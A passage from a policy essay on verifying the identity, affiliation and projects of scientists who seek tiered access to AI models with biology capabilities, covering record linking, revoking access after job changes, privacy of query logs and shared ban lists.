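| Medium | Detailed help with a virus that most laboratories can handle safely | Document check; two-factor login; evidence of a current job or of research | Okafor and Fisher. Ellery, if papers can replace a job. Haddad, after a call to her supervisor |
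| High | Redesigning surface proteins of a dangerous virus | All medium checks; a named project; approval from a competent person outside the group; a short grant | Okafor, if her university will review the project. Fisher, with an outside reviewer. Haddad and Ellery need a sponsor or funder |

At the low level the cost is mostly delay for a few people, whose cases the developer could handle by email.

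The system starts to lose users altogether at the medium level, because some will fail the document check and others won't want to give a passport to an AI company. Accepting either a job or a research record keeps Ellery eligible and reduces safety only slightly, because her papers are better evidence of expertise than a "staff" affiliation.

The high level excludes many genuine scientists, and a developer should acknowledge this when designing the scheme. Excluding them may be justified for a model that could help make a pandemic virus more dangerous, but it would be hard to defend for help with an ordinary cloning experiment. The developer could exclude fewer of them by funding a few independent reviewers for applicants who have no institution to vouch for them, which would probably cost less than building another login system.

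The developer can also leave some checks until after it has given access. Several experts interviewed by Carter and Butchello pointed out that monitoring the number or pattern of queries can reveal unusual use, and the framework suggests further verification for heavy users. Haddad could then start with a small allowance and have her supervisor confirm her role only if she needed more.

A declared project makes this monitoring much more useful. Feldman and colleagues compare a researcher who is developing an influenza vaccine with one who has said she analyses mitochondrial genomes. If both produce sequences that resemble viral proteins, a reviewer can quickly clear the first and has good reason to question the second. Without a record of each person's plans, the reviewer would have to guess. Monitoring is also one of the few measures that could catch some of the 100 genuine holders left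 at the end of the calculation.

### Joining records for one person

To combine several sources, the developer has to know that they describe the same scientist. Okafor might be "Maria Chidinma Okafor" in her passport, "Maria Okafor" at her university and "M. C. Okafor" on her early papers. Only her surname is the same in all three, and it will no longer match if she changes it. Her passport number, university identifier and ORCID iD have nothing in common.

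The developer can have Okafor connect each record herself, which is better than searching for similar names, especially for the many people called J. Lee. In one session, she signs in through her university, completes the document check and signs in to ORCID. A member of staff then reviews any mismatch in the names. To add or replace a login later, she must first sign in with one she has already connected. A friend could still complete the university login for her, so the developer might also ask for a live selfie when she first uses the high-risk model.

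Wrongly merging two people's records is usually worse than failing to connect one person's. If the developer merges two people called J. Lee, one of them gets credit for the other's career and perhaps access to a dangerous feature. If it fails to connect two of Okafor's records, she has to send an email. The developer should therefore keep records separate when in doubt. Bans are harder to handle because a missed match lets a banned user back in and a false match shuts out an innocent scientist, so a person should review possible matches with banned users.

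If a university may reassign a username after a year, REFEDS advises services to close any account whose owner hasn't logged in for a year, or to remove the username from it. An identifier that the university marks as unique avoids the problem.

### Ending access after a job change

When Okafor leaves her university, her passport stays valid and she is still the author of her papers. Only her affiliation and the approval for her project should end. But the document check will never reveal that she has left, her ORCID record may show the old job until someone adds an end date, and a visa stays valid until its expiration date.

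A university login is better, but it can still be months out of date. Even the REFEDS freshness codes only require a university to update the affiliation that other sites see when someone leaves, not to close the account. A developer that checks only whether Okafor can log in, and ignores the affiliation her university sends, could keep serving her indefinitely after she leaves.

Suppose her contract ends on 31 March and the university lets former staff keep their privileges until 30 June. The personnel office doesn't update its records until 10 July. The university sends the freshness code that gives its login server 31 days to reflect a change in those records, so the server might still report "staff" on 10 August. If she logs in that day and the developer keeps users signed in for 30 days, she has access until 9 September, more than five months after she left, even though everyone has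 followed the rules.

The developer can partly fix this by requiring the one-day freshness code and a daily login, so that her access would end soon after 10 July. But it can't shorten the university's grace period. The simplest remedy is for the developer to ask for her contract's end date when it approves her, and to end her access then unless somebody confirms an extension. Contracts also end early, so the head of her group should have to report a departure within a few days.

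An organisation that manages its own users can remove Okafor directly. OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind to the workspaces and products it has approved for each organisation, so removing her from the workspace should end her access through that employer, but an administrator has to remember to do it.

Most people who change jobs have done nothing wrong, and the developer shouldn't make them restart verification. It could suspend Okafor's access, keep the result of her document check and ask only for her new affiliation and project. If she has three months between jobs, she could keep the low-risk features based on her publications.

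### The privacy cost of a career-long record

The connections that save Okafor from repeating her checks would also let a developer build a record of her thinking. Her ORCID iD is public and stays with her for life. If the developer stored her questions under it, anyone who obtained the logs could link them to her employers, grants and papers, and see which ideas she had dropped or hadn't yet published. A rival laboratory would find that valuable, and a government that disliked her research might too.

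The developer can instead file her questions under its own random identifier, keep her passport details and ORCID iD in a separate system, and let staff connect the two only for a recorded reason, such as a suspected attack. It can also delete ordinary questions after a fixed period while keeping a record that she passed her checks. An insider with access to both systems could still link her questions to her identity, but a leak from one system would reveal much less. For low-risk features, the developer could do without her name.

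Feldman and colleagues want hosts to keep a shared list of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse. They are right that a ban by one company achieves little if the banned user can move to a competitor. But the list would have to record legal identities, because ORCID iDs are easy to replace, and an error would then affect a scientist's access at every company that uses the list.

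A shared list would also force companies to make decisions they can currently avoid. Anthropic could block the scientists in its September cases without concluding that they meant harm. With a shared list, it would have to choose between naming people whose aims it didn't understand and leaving them free to try another model. A list with reasons, expiry dates and a right of appeal would be fairer than one with only names.

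It should also leave out people who merely failed to get access. OpenAI's *Request access* describes the GPT-Rosalind preview as a limited release and tells rejected organisations that they may be eligible later. If Fisher's company is refused because there weren't enough places, another developer has no reason to know.
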